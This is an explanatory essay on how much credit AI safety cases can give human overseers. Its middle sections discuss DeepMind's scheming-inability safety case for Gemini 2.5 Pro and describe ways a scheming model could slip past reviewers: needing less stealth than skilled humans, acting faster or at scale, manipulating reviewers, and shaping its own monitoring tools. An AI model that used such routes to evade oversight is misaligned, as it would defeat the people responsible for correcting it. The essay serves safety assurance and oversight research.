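# Counting the human overseer's competence in an AI safety case

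## What is a safety case, and where does the human overseer enter it?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. This wording follows a British defence standard's definition, which *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes as highly cited. The paper traces the practice to the UK nuclear industry, which adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil, the railways and most recently high-rise housing followed, each after a disaster. The idea was that a regulator should set the goal, and the company that builds or runs the plant should have to argue that it has met the goal, because it knows the plant best. Developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) now use safety cases too. *Clear, Compelling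 Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety frameworks.

The method has critics. Habli and colleagues concede that industries adopt it more because it seems sound than because it has been proven to work. They also concede that it can become a paperwork exercise, a danger highlighted by the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft. They observe that engineers who automate part of a task have usually relied on human oversight as a central safeguard. Here, an overseer is a person who monitors an AI system, approves or audits its outputs, or takes over from it. A safety case that relies on an overseer includes a claim about that person, which needs support like any other claim.

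### The parts, and two ways to draw them

A company that lets an AI system propose changes to its payment software might make the top claim of its safety case that the system is acceptably safe to use on that software. Sub-claims break this into statements small enough to test. The argument explains why the sub-claims together are enough to support the claim above them, and the evidence (test results, analyses, incident records) supports the lowest claims directly. The context specifies which version of the AI system, which software and how many changes a day the case covers. Assumptions are statements that the company relies on but deliberately leaves unsupported. ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering*, the international standard for such documents, requires a top claim, argumentation, evidence and explicit assumptions, but sets no requirements for their quality.

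Two notations are common. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) came out of the University of York in the early 1990s. In SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), which the Safety-Critical Systems Club publishes, claims are "goals" in rectangles, steps of argument are "strategies" in parallelograms, and references to evidence are "solutions" in circles. Context and assumptions have symbols of their own. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* is a sparer notation with the three elements in its name, where a claim is any statement that a reader can assess as true or false. An invented fragment about a human reviewer looks much the same in both:

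| GSN | CAE | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Claim | Human reviewers stop at least nine in ten of the harmful changes that reach them. |
| Strategy | Argument | Argue from the reviewers' detection rate on seeded errors to their rate on real ones. |
| Solution | Evidence | Report of the March trial: 188 of 200 seeded errors found. |

Seeded errors are known errors that testers plant in otherwise verified work to see whether reviewers find them. The first line is a human-based safety claim, a statement that a person will do a given action reliably enough when needed.

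The jump from the third line to the first is larger than it looks. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), which summarizes a stricter form of CAE, requires it to be written as two steps. A "measured claim" records what the evidence is, in this case that these reviewers found 188 of 200 planted errors in March. A separate claim above it states what the evidence means, in this case that reviewers will stop nine in ten harmful changes in live use. Nearly all the difficulty of counting people in a safety case lies in justifying the step from the first claim to the second.

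### Defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim or a step of the argument. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in current wind conditions. The defeater is that there may be wind shear or turbulence higher up.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters into three kinds by what they attack, and the fragment above is open to all three. An incident log showing that reviewers let through five of twenty harmful changes would rebut the claim itself. If the reviewers knew that the March batch was a test, that would undermine the evidence, because people look harder when they expect errors. If the planted errors were textbook mistakes but the AI system's own errors look plausible, the evidence may be sound, but an undercutting defeater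 still breaks the inference from it to the claim. Undercutting defeaters are the easiest kind to overlook when the reviewers are human.

Safety engineers disagree about how far an unresolved defeater should affect the claims above it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats the challenged claim and every claim above it, up to the top, as unsupported until the team resolves the defeater. SCSC leaves the extent of the effect to expert judgement, so a higher claim may still hold, with less support. Bloomfield and Rushby allow a defeater to remain unresolved only if the case's authors declare it a residual risk. SCSC's more lenient rule works for human overseers only if the case already states how much of the safety depends on them, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the remaining safeguards are enough.

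### Four jobs under one name

"Human oversight" covers several kinds of work, and two papers together distinguish four jobs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) separates the person who approves each action from the one who supervises and audits samples. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates detecting a system's errors from taking over when it fails. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objected that the Google DeepMind case it reviewed did not adequately specify, in operational terms, what its oversight consisted of.

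A continuous monitor watches a system as it runs and steps in when something looks wrong. Gaube and colleagues treat this as signal detection, in which the relevant cue has to be on the screen and the person has to notice it and read it correctly. The monitor needs a broad grasp of the whole process more than deep knowledge of any one item. The typical failure is missing the one cue that matters after hours in which nothing happens.

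An approver decides on single actions before they take effect. Ghanem holds that an approver should count as oversight only if they can do the task, can see the evidence behind the proposal, and have enough time. Approvers fail by consenting to actions they should reject, and Ghanem treats it as a warning sign when an approver never overrules a machine that is known to make errors.

Auditors look at a sample of outputs after the fact. They have time to investigate in depth, which takes patience and expertise. An auditor who reads a random one in twenty outputs and never makes a mistake still misses 95 per cent of one-off errors. If the same fault recurs a hundred times, the chance that at least one instance lands in the sample is above 99 per cent. A safety case can therefore give auditing credit for catching repeated faults whose individual consequences are tolerable, but almost no credit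 for preventing a single catastrophe. Ghanem predicts that when a system takes many actions, all of them reversible, auditing a sample will catch more than requiring approval for every action, because approvers get tired. This hypothesis has a proposed test but no experimental support yet.

The fallback is the person who takes over when the automation fails or reaches its limits. That person must be able to do the work by hand and must quickly rebuild an understanding of the situation. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, a review of oversight studies by Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025), reports a figure from automated driving of about 27 seconds for a person to recover from a secondary task before taking control. A car at 100 kilometres an hour travels about 750 metres in that time, so a fallback who is fully awake and makes the right decision can still act too late.

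One person may hold several of these jobs. A radiologist can correct a single AI report and also tell the people who maintain the system about a pattern of errors. But evidence that someone can do one job is weak evidence that they can do another. The March trial tested approvers on reading code, so it is no evidence that the same people could take over the payment system at three in the morning.

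### Training, competence, vigilance and authority

Safety cases tend to use training records as evidence for claims about people, because those records are easy to produce. Training means that someone attended a course and perhaps passed it. Competence is the demonstrated ability to do the task to a set standard. Vigilance is staying attentive over time to rare events that need a response. Authority is the recognised power to stop or change what the system does, together with a working means of doing so.

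At the payment company, a person can have any one of the four without the others. A new graduate has finished the course on reviewing AI-written code but cannot find a planted error in a currency conversion. A veteran engineer who never took the course finds nearly all the planted errors in a quiet room, but approves the two-hundredth change on a Friday after a glance. A contractor reads every line as carefully at five o'clock as at nine, but does not know the rounding rules, so sees nothing wrong. The release manager does not read code, but is the only person who can block a release.

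*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of oversight under EU law, calls records like the graduate's certificate a poor proxy for the ability to override. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is present but lacks the practical capacity to judge independently.

Each property needs its own measurement. Ghanem proposes testing competence by the share of seeded errors a reviewer catches unaided, and vigilance by tracking that share over time along with how often the reviewer overrules the machine. Authority is measured by the time it takes to halt the system in an exercise. Gaube and colleagues add willingness, which the other properties do not guarantee. An overseer may see the problem and be able to halt the system, but not do so because stopping is costly. Habli and colleagues make a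 related point about workplaces where people do not feel safe disagreeing with the AI system.

### The arithmetic of credit

Credit is the reduction in risk that a safety case attributes to a safeguard. Suppose the payment company's AI system proposes 20 harmful changes a year. An automated checker, software that flags suspected errors, misses one in ten, so two a year get past it. If a human reviewer then misses one in ten of those, 0.2 a year reach the live system, or one every five years. Each safeguard has cut the frequency of harm tenfold. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives one in ten as the typical assumption for how often an operator fails to act correctly when required, if the system is well designed.

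Multiplying the failure rates of several layers is valid only if the layers fail independently, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes explicit. The multiplication makes layers look very powerful. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), ten layers that each fail one time in ten all fail together once in ten billion.

They often don't, because some errors are hard for everyone. Write $c$ for the checker's chance of missing a particular error and $r$ for the reviewer's. If difficulty is the only thing linking them, the chance that both miss an error drawn at random is

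$$P(\text{both miss}) = \mathbb{E}[c]\,\mathbb{E}[r] + \mathrm{Cov}(c, r).$$

Ghanem uses this formula for an AI system that writes code and a verifier that checks it, following a model that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985 for separately developed versions of a program. The first term is the product we would get if the two were independent. The second, the covariance, is positive when the errors that are hard for one are also hard for the other.

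Suppose nine in ten errors are easy, and the checker and the reviewer each miss 5 per cent of them. The other one in ten are hard, and each misses 55 per cent of those. Each still misses one in ten errors overall, but together they miss 3.25 per cent, instead of the 1 per cent expected if their misses were independent. As a result, 0.65 harmful changes get through each year instead of 0.2. The reviewer deserves credit for roughly a threefold reduction, not the tenfold reduction claimed in the safety case. Because the checker has already removed most of the easy errors, those that reach the reviewer are mostly hard, and the reviewer misses about a third of them. A trial on a representative mix of all errors would not reveal this, because it would show the reviewer missing only one in ten.

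Dependence can also come from the way the work is arranged. A reviewer who opens only the changes that the checker flags gets no credit for catching the checker's misses, however skilled the reviewer is. A reviewer who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view also loses some independence, partly through automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid's wrong advice or to miss what it does not flag. Process-safety inspectors already act on this kind of reasoning. HSE's laboratory (HSL, 2016) lists a shared sensor or other demands on the operator's time as grounds for refusing credit.

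Ghanem argues that there is still a case for using human overseers, because a human and a model learn in different ways from different material, so their errors should overlap less than those of two models with similar training. This is plausible, but the overlap has to be measured for each pairing of person and AI system, and again whenever the system changes.

### A dated test and a lasting claim

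A safety case has to hold for as long as the system is in use. ONR's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), the UK nuclear regulator's guide for its inspectors, describes a safety case as a document that draws on past experience, is "written in the present" and sets expectations for future operation. Feakins and colleagues criticize much of the work on frontier AI for focusing on the moment of deployment and covering too little of the decisions before it and the years after it.

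The mismatch is acute for a human overseer because the evidence comes from particular people on a particular date. In the fragment, the reviewers found the 188 errors in March. In November the safety case still includes the claim that they stop nine in ten errors, but conditions have changed. Two of the six reviewers have left, and the team has lost some of its reasoning about which doubts it had considered and why it dismissed them, a loss that Gohar and colleagues find with staff turnover generally. The company has updated the AI system twice, its errors are rarer and subtler, and the review queue has doubled. The remaining reviewers have gone months without finding anything serious and now write little code of their own.

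## What do today's AI safety cases and laws assume about the people who oversee AI?

The payment company's safety case contains a detection rate for its reviewers, though that rate is out of date. Google DeepMind's safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro also depends on people, but it contains no such figure. Phuong and colleagues published it in 2025 in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. The case addresses scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Its top claim is that even if the model had such aims, it could not cause severe harm when used inside the company.

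### How oversight sets the pass mark

DeepMind argues that to cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning a working knowledge of what it is and where it is running. DeepMind also argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have both abilities, citing five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

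To explain why an AI system would need so much stealth to cause severe harm, DeepMind relies on a premise about people: "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026), Stephen Barrett and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning behind it. Ordinary oversight has historically been enough to stop all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company, so an AI system under comparable oversight would have to be as stealthy as those few people.

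This gives the overseers a larger part in the argument than they seem to have. Write $s$ for the model's stealth and $s^*$ for the least stealth that would get harmful work past the company's staff. The stealth half of the argument works only if

$$s < s^*.$$

DeepMind's tests provide evidence about $s$, but the value of $s^*$ depends on the premise about oversight. Suppose the best humans would score 100 on some scale of stealth and the model scores 60. If it takes a score of 100 to get past the company's reviewers, the model falls well short. If the reviewers are tired, rushed or too few, and a score of 50 is enough, the same model could get past them. The safety case thus relies heavily on the company's staff to oversee the model well, without stating how well, and further testing of the model would not show whether they do.

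### What the external reviewers did

The six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the case for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, the stricter form of CAE. To avoid groupthink, everyone first read the case alone and wrote down their doubts. Two of the team then went through every claim, taking one branch each, and criticised each other's findings. The team also worked out ways the model could contribute to severe harm, and wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the conclusion does not follow. DeepMind clarified the top claim beforehand and had a chance to comment on a draft.

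Barrett and colleagues found much to praise in the safety case. An inability claim avoids the harder problem of proving that a model has good aims. They call the tests thoughtful and commend DeepMind for releasing them openly. They also consider the case more explicit about its structure and some of its weak points than most public safety justifications for frontier models.

The reviewers list twenty defeaters and mark ten as already noted by DeepMind. Five of those ten concern oversight. A model might have some other superhuman ability, such as in coding, that lets it do harm in ways its overseers cannot follow. It might act faster than people can respond. It might have many more opportunities than an employee, and so need less stealth. Companies might oversee AI systems less closely than they oversee staff, especially when the systems submit large volumes of code for review. A developer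 might also have economic reasons not to pay for oversight as strong as the argument assumes.

DeepMind regarded these defeaters as important but expected the case to hold for the near future. The reviewers object that DeepMind neither estimated the risk each defeater leaves nor explained why that risk is acceptable. How serious this omission is depends on the document's purpose. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the document, but the reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind relied on it in deciding to deploy the model or meant it as exploratory research. They applied the standard for a deployment decision, but a research paper can reasonably list open doubts without resolving them.

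Several of the complaints are about departures from the notation and rules of Assurance 2.0, which co-author Robin Bloomfield developed with John Rushby. The complaint about human oversight does not depend on that method, because anyone who asked for the evidence behind the premise would find the same gap.

### The counter-case on human oversight

The diagram of DeepMind's argument labels the support for the premise "threat modelling and examples". Barrett and colleagues found no formal threat modelling, worked examples or data in the paper, only a short paragraph drawing the analogy with employees. They dispute the premise on several grounds in their counter-case.

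The most basic problem is that nobody outside DeepMind could check the case. It does not specify who reviews the model's work, who may approve it, how quickly someone can step in, how concerns reach someone with the power to act, or how anyone would shut the system down. It also doesn't make clear whether "internal deployment" means DeepMind or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. Depending on the team, a reviewer may be a specialist with an hour for each change or a busy generalist with two minutes.

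The comparison with employees is also weak. AI systems work faster and at larger scale than people, and can produce more than any realistic number of reviewers could read. Instances of one model share the same weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), so they can all fail in the same way at once, which colleagues in an office usually don't. This is the same dependence problem as in the arithmetic of credit, but it applies here to the AI workers rather than to the safeguards against them.

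The reviewers expect companies to oversee AI less strictly in practice than the premise requires. Review costs money and slows work down, and the number of people checking output is unlikely to grow with its volume. As a model builds up a good record, people trust it more and look less closely, and may relax the permissions it needs before acting. Their judgement also suffers from automation bias, fatigue from too many alerts, time pressure, and a wrong idea of what the system can reach or do. A model's output can also manipulate the person reading it. The counter-case cites DeepMind's own tests, in which models swayed human decisions 35 to 56 per cent of the time without detection.

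Elsewhere in the review, Barrett and colleagues call the test behind that last figure weak evidence about stealth, because persuasive writing, poor oversight or hurried participants could all have produced the result. But the cause matters less when deciding how much credit overseers deserve, since a person who makes the wrong decision has failed as a safeguard either way. How far the figure applies to a company's own reviewers depends on how closely their skill, time and incentives match the participants', and only a test of those reviewers would settle it.

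According to the counter-case, the oversight is also not stable. If AI systems help write the monitoring software, tests and logs, overseers depend on tools made partly by the systems they oversee. The reviewers also describe how oversight could weaken more slowly, without any scheming by the model. Teams first give a model low-risk jobs such as unit tests. It does them well, so they give it the work of senior engineers and gradually supervise it less. Eventually the staff no longer understand the software well enough to notice when something has gone wrong. The reviewers rate this as highly plausible unless a company actively resists it, even if the model's aims are exactly what its developer intended.

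### Two outages and a trading loss

Barrett and colleagues challenge the claim that people under default oversight cannot cause severe harm by citing two incidents in which they did. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers cite an estimate of $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed erroneous code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both incidents, someone had access to a powerful channel and the ordinary controls failed, so causing the harm required no stealth.

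DeepMind's case does not define "severe", and whether these incidents refute the premise depends on that definition. The reviewers set their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in a single incident. The CrowdStrike outage meets that threshold, but Knight Capital's trading loss does not. In other work, DeepMind has described severe harms as ones consequential enough to significantly harm humanity. Even a worldwide computer outage might not meet that standard.

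Both incidents were also accidents, whereas DeepMind's argument concerns a model that intends harm. The reviewers still reasonably infer that controls that missed an honest mistake would probably miss a deliberate change that looked like one. Société Générale is the closer parallel. In 2008 the French bank lost about €4.9 billion on unauthorised positions that one of its traders had concealed, and the reviewers judge that this did not take top human-level covert behaviour either. The examples leave the premise without support, at least for harms measured in billions. They don't show how often default oversight fails, because the reviewers chose them because they were failures and no one has counted the harmful changes that ordinary review stopped.

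To remedy this, the reviewers propose gathering evidence from operation. DeepMind could measure how well its own reviewers and monitors perform in realistic conditions against a system trying to get past them, and show that the layers of oversight fail independently. It could also restrict the claim to a named environment with named oversight mechanisms, so that the case no longer applies where those are missing. At present the case is meant to cover the model's immediate successors for four months, a limit the reviewers criticise as informal and not tied to anything measurable. They also point out that DeepMind is working to improve several abilities that the argument relies on the model lacking, such as planning, because customers want them.

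### Testing the model and neglecting the organisation

The gap in DeepMind's case fits a broader pattern that Feakins and colleagues criticised in March 2026. Researchers who promote safety cases for frontier AI justify them by their record in nuclear power, aviation and similar industries. Feakins and colleagues argue that this justification works only if AI safety cases also use those industries' methods, and that many of those methods are missing. They contrast the focus on deployment in AI safety cases with aviation, where an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and test flights are one check among many.

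A test at release covers only the model, not how a company recruits its reviewers, how much they practise or how many it will employ next year. Hilton and colleagues, in a research agenda for AI safety cases, imply that arguments from organisational and training culture matter only for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues think the reverse is more likely, since the more capable and opaque a system is, the more its safety depends on the organisation around it. A possible reason for Hilton and colleagues' view is that reviewers' care makes little difference if a model can outwit any of them. But a developer who believes this cannot also rely on the reviewers in the safety case, as DeepMind's premise does.

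Another of Barrett and colleagues' counter-cases is about the same neglect. Other safety-critical industries require companies to assure the competence of staff in safety roles, and the reviewers find no comparable framework for people who evaluate AI. They see DeepMind's own caveats as a symptom of this gap. DeepMind wrote that its human baselines, the scores of people who tried the same tests, "should be taken with a pinch of salt", and called its thresholds "somewhat arbitrary". The reviewers would expect a process for assuring competence to catch such problems before anyone used the results as safety evidence.

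Other developers publish their reasoning in other forms, such as Anthropic's sabotage risk reports. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed one of these reports in October 2025 and another, on Claude Opus 4.6, in March 2026. Barrett and colleagues describe METR's reviews as the closest work to their own, except that their own team had little contact with the developer.

Their recommendations apply to any document of this kind that relies on human review. A developer should describe the oversight in enough detail for an outsider to judge whether it would still work under pressure, give examples of failures and near misses, and show that the controls were operating in the setting the argument covers. At the payment company, that would mean disclosing the six reviewers' roles and training, how many changes each of them sees in a day, and the results and conditions of the March trial.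 Logs of changes that reviewers blocked would also help.

Proposals for AI control aim to make a model safe to use even if it cannot be trusted. They use limited human auditing to check selected outputs, and have often assumed that the audits are accurate.

### What a specified oversight regime would contain

Gaube and colleagues provide much of the vocabulary that DeepMind's case lacks. Their framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany for specialists in computing, psychology, philosophy and law. They define oversight as a deliberate activity, so an organisation has to assign particular people to it and train them. They judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By this measure, a qualified and diligent reviewer who changes no outcome has not provided effective oversight.

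The framework separates the work that an AI system does or assists from the oversight of that work, and divides the oversight into at least three layers. People in the real-time layer stop or correct single outputs before the outputs do damage. People in the systemic layer look at patterns over days or weeks and change the system, the task or the staffing. People in the compliance layer enforce laws and contracts. At the payment company, a reviewer who blocks a faulty currency conversion works in the real-time layer. An engineer who notices that conversions go wrong every month, and has the AI system retrained, works in the systemic layer. A compliance officer might suspend the system because a contract with a bank requires it. People in the different layers have to pass information to each other.

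In every layer, the overseer repeats a loop of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding, intervening and watching what the intervention did. Besides authority, skill and willingness, the overseer needs an accurate picture of the situation to intervene, and people who share the job need to coordinate. The action also has to be feasible at that moment, given the time, effort and cost involved.

They also rank three goals an organisation may expect its overseers to meet. Handover, the fallback's job, is the least demanding, followed by error detection. The most demanding is synergy, in which people and AI together do better than either alone. This requires overseers to accept correct outputs as well as catch wrong ones. The payment company's trial did not measure whether reviewers accepted correct changes, so a useless reviewer who rejected every change would still have found all 200 seeded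 errors.

The framework includes a template for documenting this, which the team filled in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, writing down the roles exposed a risk that two official overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. These exercises tested whether the template prompts useful questions, but not whether any of the oversight worked.

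The template is less detailed on competence. Its personnel entry covers the knowledge and skills that the job requires, but not proof that current staff have them or the date of the last check. Gaube and colleagues recognise that overseers need to know how AI models behave and fail, as well as having expertise in the task itself, and that using the AI may erode that expertise because people practise less and get less feedback. They call for deliberate investment in training and in maintaining capability over the long term, but don't specify how much, how often or by what measure.

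### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns some of these conditions into legal duties. It divides them between providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, who use the systems in their work.

| Article | Who must act | What it requires concerning people | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers | Measures to support the AI literacy of staff | February 2025; weakened July 2026 |
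| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | A design that people can oversee effectively, and that enables them to remain aware of automation bias | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 26(2) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Overseers with competence, training, authority and support | December 2027 or August 2028 |

Article 4 has the widest scope, because it covers all kinds of AI systems, but it is also the weakest. It originally required companies to ensure their staff were AI-literate. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires them only to take measures that support the development of literacy. Its preamble gives two reasons: a strict duty would not suit every kind of company, and it burdened smaller ones in particular. The change entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the text. A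 company can now comply by offering a sensible course, whether or not its employees reach any particular level of literacy.

The duties on human oversight are stronger, but they do not apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists in an annex, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline last updated in October 2026. The same 2026 regulation postponed these deadlines, partly because the technical standards were late. Companies that follow such a standard are presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. So no official standard yet defines what makes an overseer competent.

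Many systems will fall outside these duties. The European Commission estimated that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market would be high-risk. The uses listed as high-risk include education, asylum and criminal proceedings. An AI system that writes code inside a software company or an AI developer does not obviously fall under any of the listed uses.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine Article 14 as adopted in 2024, which is, as far as they know, the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They doubt that it will achieve much. The provider has to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but the bias arises at the deployer, where workload, motivation and the organisation of the work also contribute to it. The Act also requires awareness of the bias when it could have regulated the bias itself as a risk, and an overseer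 who knows about automation bias may still approve whatever the system recommends.

They also expect the provision to be hard to enforce. To prove that an overseer relied too much on a machine, an authority would need to know the right decision, and for many decisions, such as whom to hire, nobody does. Seeded errors partly avoid this problem because the tester knows the answer in advance, but they suit code or medical images much better than hiring.

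Article 26(2) comes closest to a rule about competence. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* reproduce the wording from before the 2026 amendment, which requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support. The drafters rightly list competence and training separately. One could also read a continuing duty into the text, since someone whose skill has faded no longer has the necessary competence. But the provision sets no test, pass mark or interval for reassessment. A deployer could point to an assessment from the day it appointed the overseer, and an authority that disagreed would have to find its own grounds for calling that assessment out of date.

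The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2023, also leaves organisations to decide what level of operator proficiency and human oversight is enough. It calls for them to define, assess and document their processes for both.

European legislators knew that competence can fade. Laux and Ruschemeier quote an opinion in which the European Parliament warned that people may come to trust AI more than their own judgement and then miss opportunities to gain experience and refine their skills. The Parliament wanted to address this partly through oversight "based on appropriate training". The Act's final recitals, which explain the purpose of its articles, no longer contain this explicit warning about automation bias.

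## How much do nuclear and chemical plants credit a trained operator?

Some defences in nuclear and chemical plants work only if an operator notices a problem and responds correctly, so both industries have had to settle how to judge an overseer's competence and how often to check it. The EU's AI Act leaves both questions open. In the British chemical industry, engineers typically count an operator's response to an alarm as a tenfold reduction in risk. One US nuclear method starts from a failure rate of about 1 in 90 for a trained crew with enough time and clear procedures. In both industries, giving an operator more credit requires more evidence, and training records are only part of that evidence.

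### From an action to an error probability

Engineers use human reliability analysis to estimate how often people will fail at a task. The analysis starts with a description of the task and ends with a numerical estimate if the safety case needs one. *Human Reliability Analysis* (2022), from the UK nuclear regulator ONR, explains what ONR's inspectors should look for. ONR lets the company choose its method but expects the work to cover the same stages whichever it chooses.

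One common task the guide mentions is responding to an alarm on a glovebox, a sealed cabinet in which workers handle radioactive material through built-in gloves. The pressure inside stays below room pressure so that any leak flows inwards, and the alarm sounds if it rises. Suppose a safety case includes the claim that an operator who hears the alarm will start a standby fan within ten minutes.

ONR's *Procedure Design and Administrative Controls* (2022) ranks engineered safeguards above human action, so the company's safety case should first explain why the standby fan needs a person to start it and cannot start by itself. The evidence for the human action should then be in proportion to the risk reduction that the company claims for it.

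Next, the company identifies every human action that could affect safety. A technician servicing the standby fan might leave it disconnected, and nobody would notice until they needed it. A worker might tear a glove and start the leak. ONR expects the analysis to cover these errors as well as failure to respond to the alarm, and to include engineers and managers who never touch the glovebox. The company classifies each action by how much safety depends on it, just as it classifies a pump or a valve.

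Task analysis breaks the action into steps. The operator hears the alarm, works out which glovebox it concerns, finds the switch, starts the fan and checks that the pressure has fallen. For each step, the analyst asks what could go wrong (including deliberate short-cuts), whether the operator would notice, and how long the step takes compared with the time available. A discussion around a table with drawings is the weakest evidence, and a walk through the real plant is better. For a new or complicated task with serious consequences, ONR may expect realistic trials. ONR wants the analysis to describe how people actually do the work, which can differ from the written procedure. It is also wary of error rates taken from a plant's own records, because people under-report failures.

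The analyst then looks at performance shaping factors, the conditions that make an error more or less likely, such as training, workload, staffing and the layout of the controls. These can change during an emergency, as smoke spreads or an instrument fails. The analyst only then estimates a human error probability, the chance that the operator fails on one occasion. ONR expects a second analyst to be able to reach a similar figure. The case needs a robust justification if the first analyst has lowered the probability because conditions are good.

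If the case relies on several human actions in the same accident, the analyst raises the error probabilities for the later ones to allow for dependence between the actions. The analyst then caps the total reliability claimed for people at a limiting value. This cap allows for errors that nobody predicted and for causes that could affect all the actions together, such as a poor safety culture.

ONR's principles also let a company claim an operator's action as part of a safety measure only if the operator has enough time, and enough information to diagnose the fault. An existing plant must also have suitable training and written procedures that people reliably follow. Good training cannot make up for the lack of any other condition. The external reviewers of DeepMind's safety case pictured a busy generalist with two minutes to review each change. If a task analysis showed that a proper review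 takes twenty minutes, a company following ONR's principles could claim nothing for the generalist's review.

Some companies try to avoid this work by claiming very little credit for their operators. They may argue that the plant would meet its risk target even if every human error probability were 1. ONR advises inspectors to treat this argument with caution, because it holds only if the company has found all the possible errors and the links between them, which is hard to show without the analysis. The company may also use it as an excuse not to make reasonable improvements, and staff may come to accept errors as normal. The same objection applies to an AI developer that claims no credit for its reviewers, since a reviewer who wrongly approves a change to the monitoring software can make things worse than having no reviewer.

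### How training enters the number

SPAR-H, a method that Idaho National Laboratory developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, shows exactly how much training changes an estimate of human error. Its manual, NUREG/CR-6883 (Gertman et al., 2005), splits a task into diagnosis and action. Diagnosis covers all the thinking, from interpreting confusing readings to deciding to act, and has a base error probability of 0.01. Action covers carrying out the decision, such as by pressing a button, and has a base error probability of 0.001. The analyst rates eight performance shaping factors and multiplies each base probability by the multipliers for those ratings.

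With every other factor at its normal level, experience and training have the following effect:

| Experience and training | Diagnosis | Action | Chance of failure overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 | 0.001 × 3 = 0.003 | about 0.103, or 1 in 10 |
| Nominal | 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 | 0.001 × 1 = 0.001 | about 0.011, or 1 in 91 |
| High | 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 | 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005 | about 0.0055, or 1 in 182 |

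A poorly trained operator is thus almost nineteen times as likely to fail as a highly trained one. Nearly all of that difference is between low and nominal training. Moving from nominal to high only halves the failure rate, so a company whose operators are already adequately trained cannot claim much more credit by training them further. Diagnosis accounts for most of the total in every row, so training people to press the stop button would do little to lower it if they still could not tell when to press the button.

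An operator's category depends on more than years in the job. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) defines "low" as less than six months of relevant experience or training, but not as a firm rule. An analyst might also rate training as low if it does not cover the situation, if the simulator behaves differently from the plant, or if people rarely rehearse the skill. Whaley and colleagues note that someone who has trained well for five months may be better qualified than someone who has trained only occasionally for years.

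Credit can therefore fall even when nobody leaves. If a company stops rehearsing a rare emergency and its operators' rating drops from nominal to low, the estimated failure rate rises from 1 in 91 to 1 in 10. The method has no rule for how many months without practice would justify the lower rating, so the analyst has to judge.

When analysts using SPAR-H do not know enough about the operators' training, they enter "insufficient information", which has the same value as nominal. This is reasonable for a risk analyst producing a best estimate for a whole plant, but it would be much too generous in a safety case, because a company with no training records would receive the same credit as one that had tested its staff.

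Bad conditions can also add up to a probability above 1. Suppose the operator is poorly trained, has barely enough time and works with a poor display. Each of these multiplies the chance of a diagnosis error by ten, and together they would turn 0.01 into 10. SPAR-H avoids this with a correction in which $N$ is the base rate and $M$ the product of the multipliers:

$$P = \frac{N M}{N(M-1)+1} = \frac{0.01 \times 1000}{0.01 \times 999 + 1} \approx 0.91.$$

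The analyst would expect this operator to misjudge the situation nine times in ten. Whaley and colleagues warn against counting the same problem twice, for example by rating a task as highly complex only because the operator is badly trained for it.

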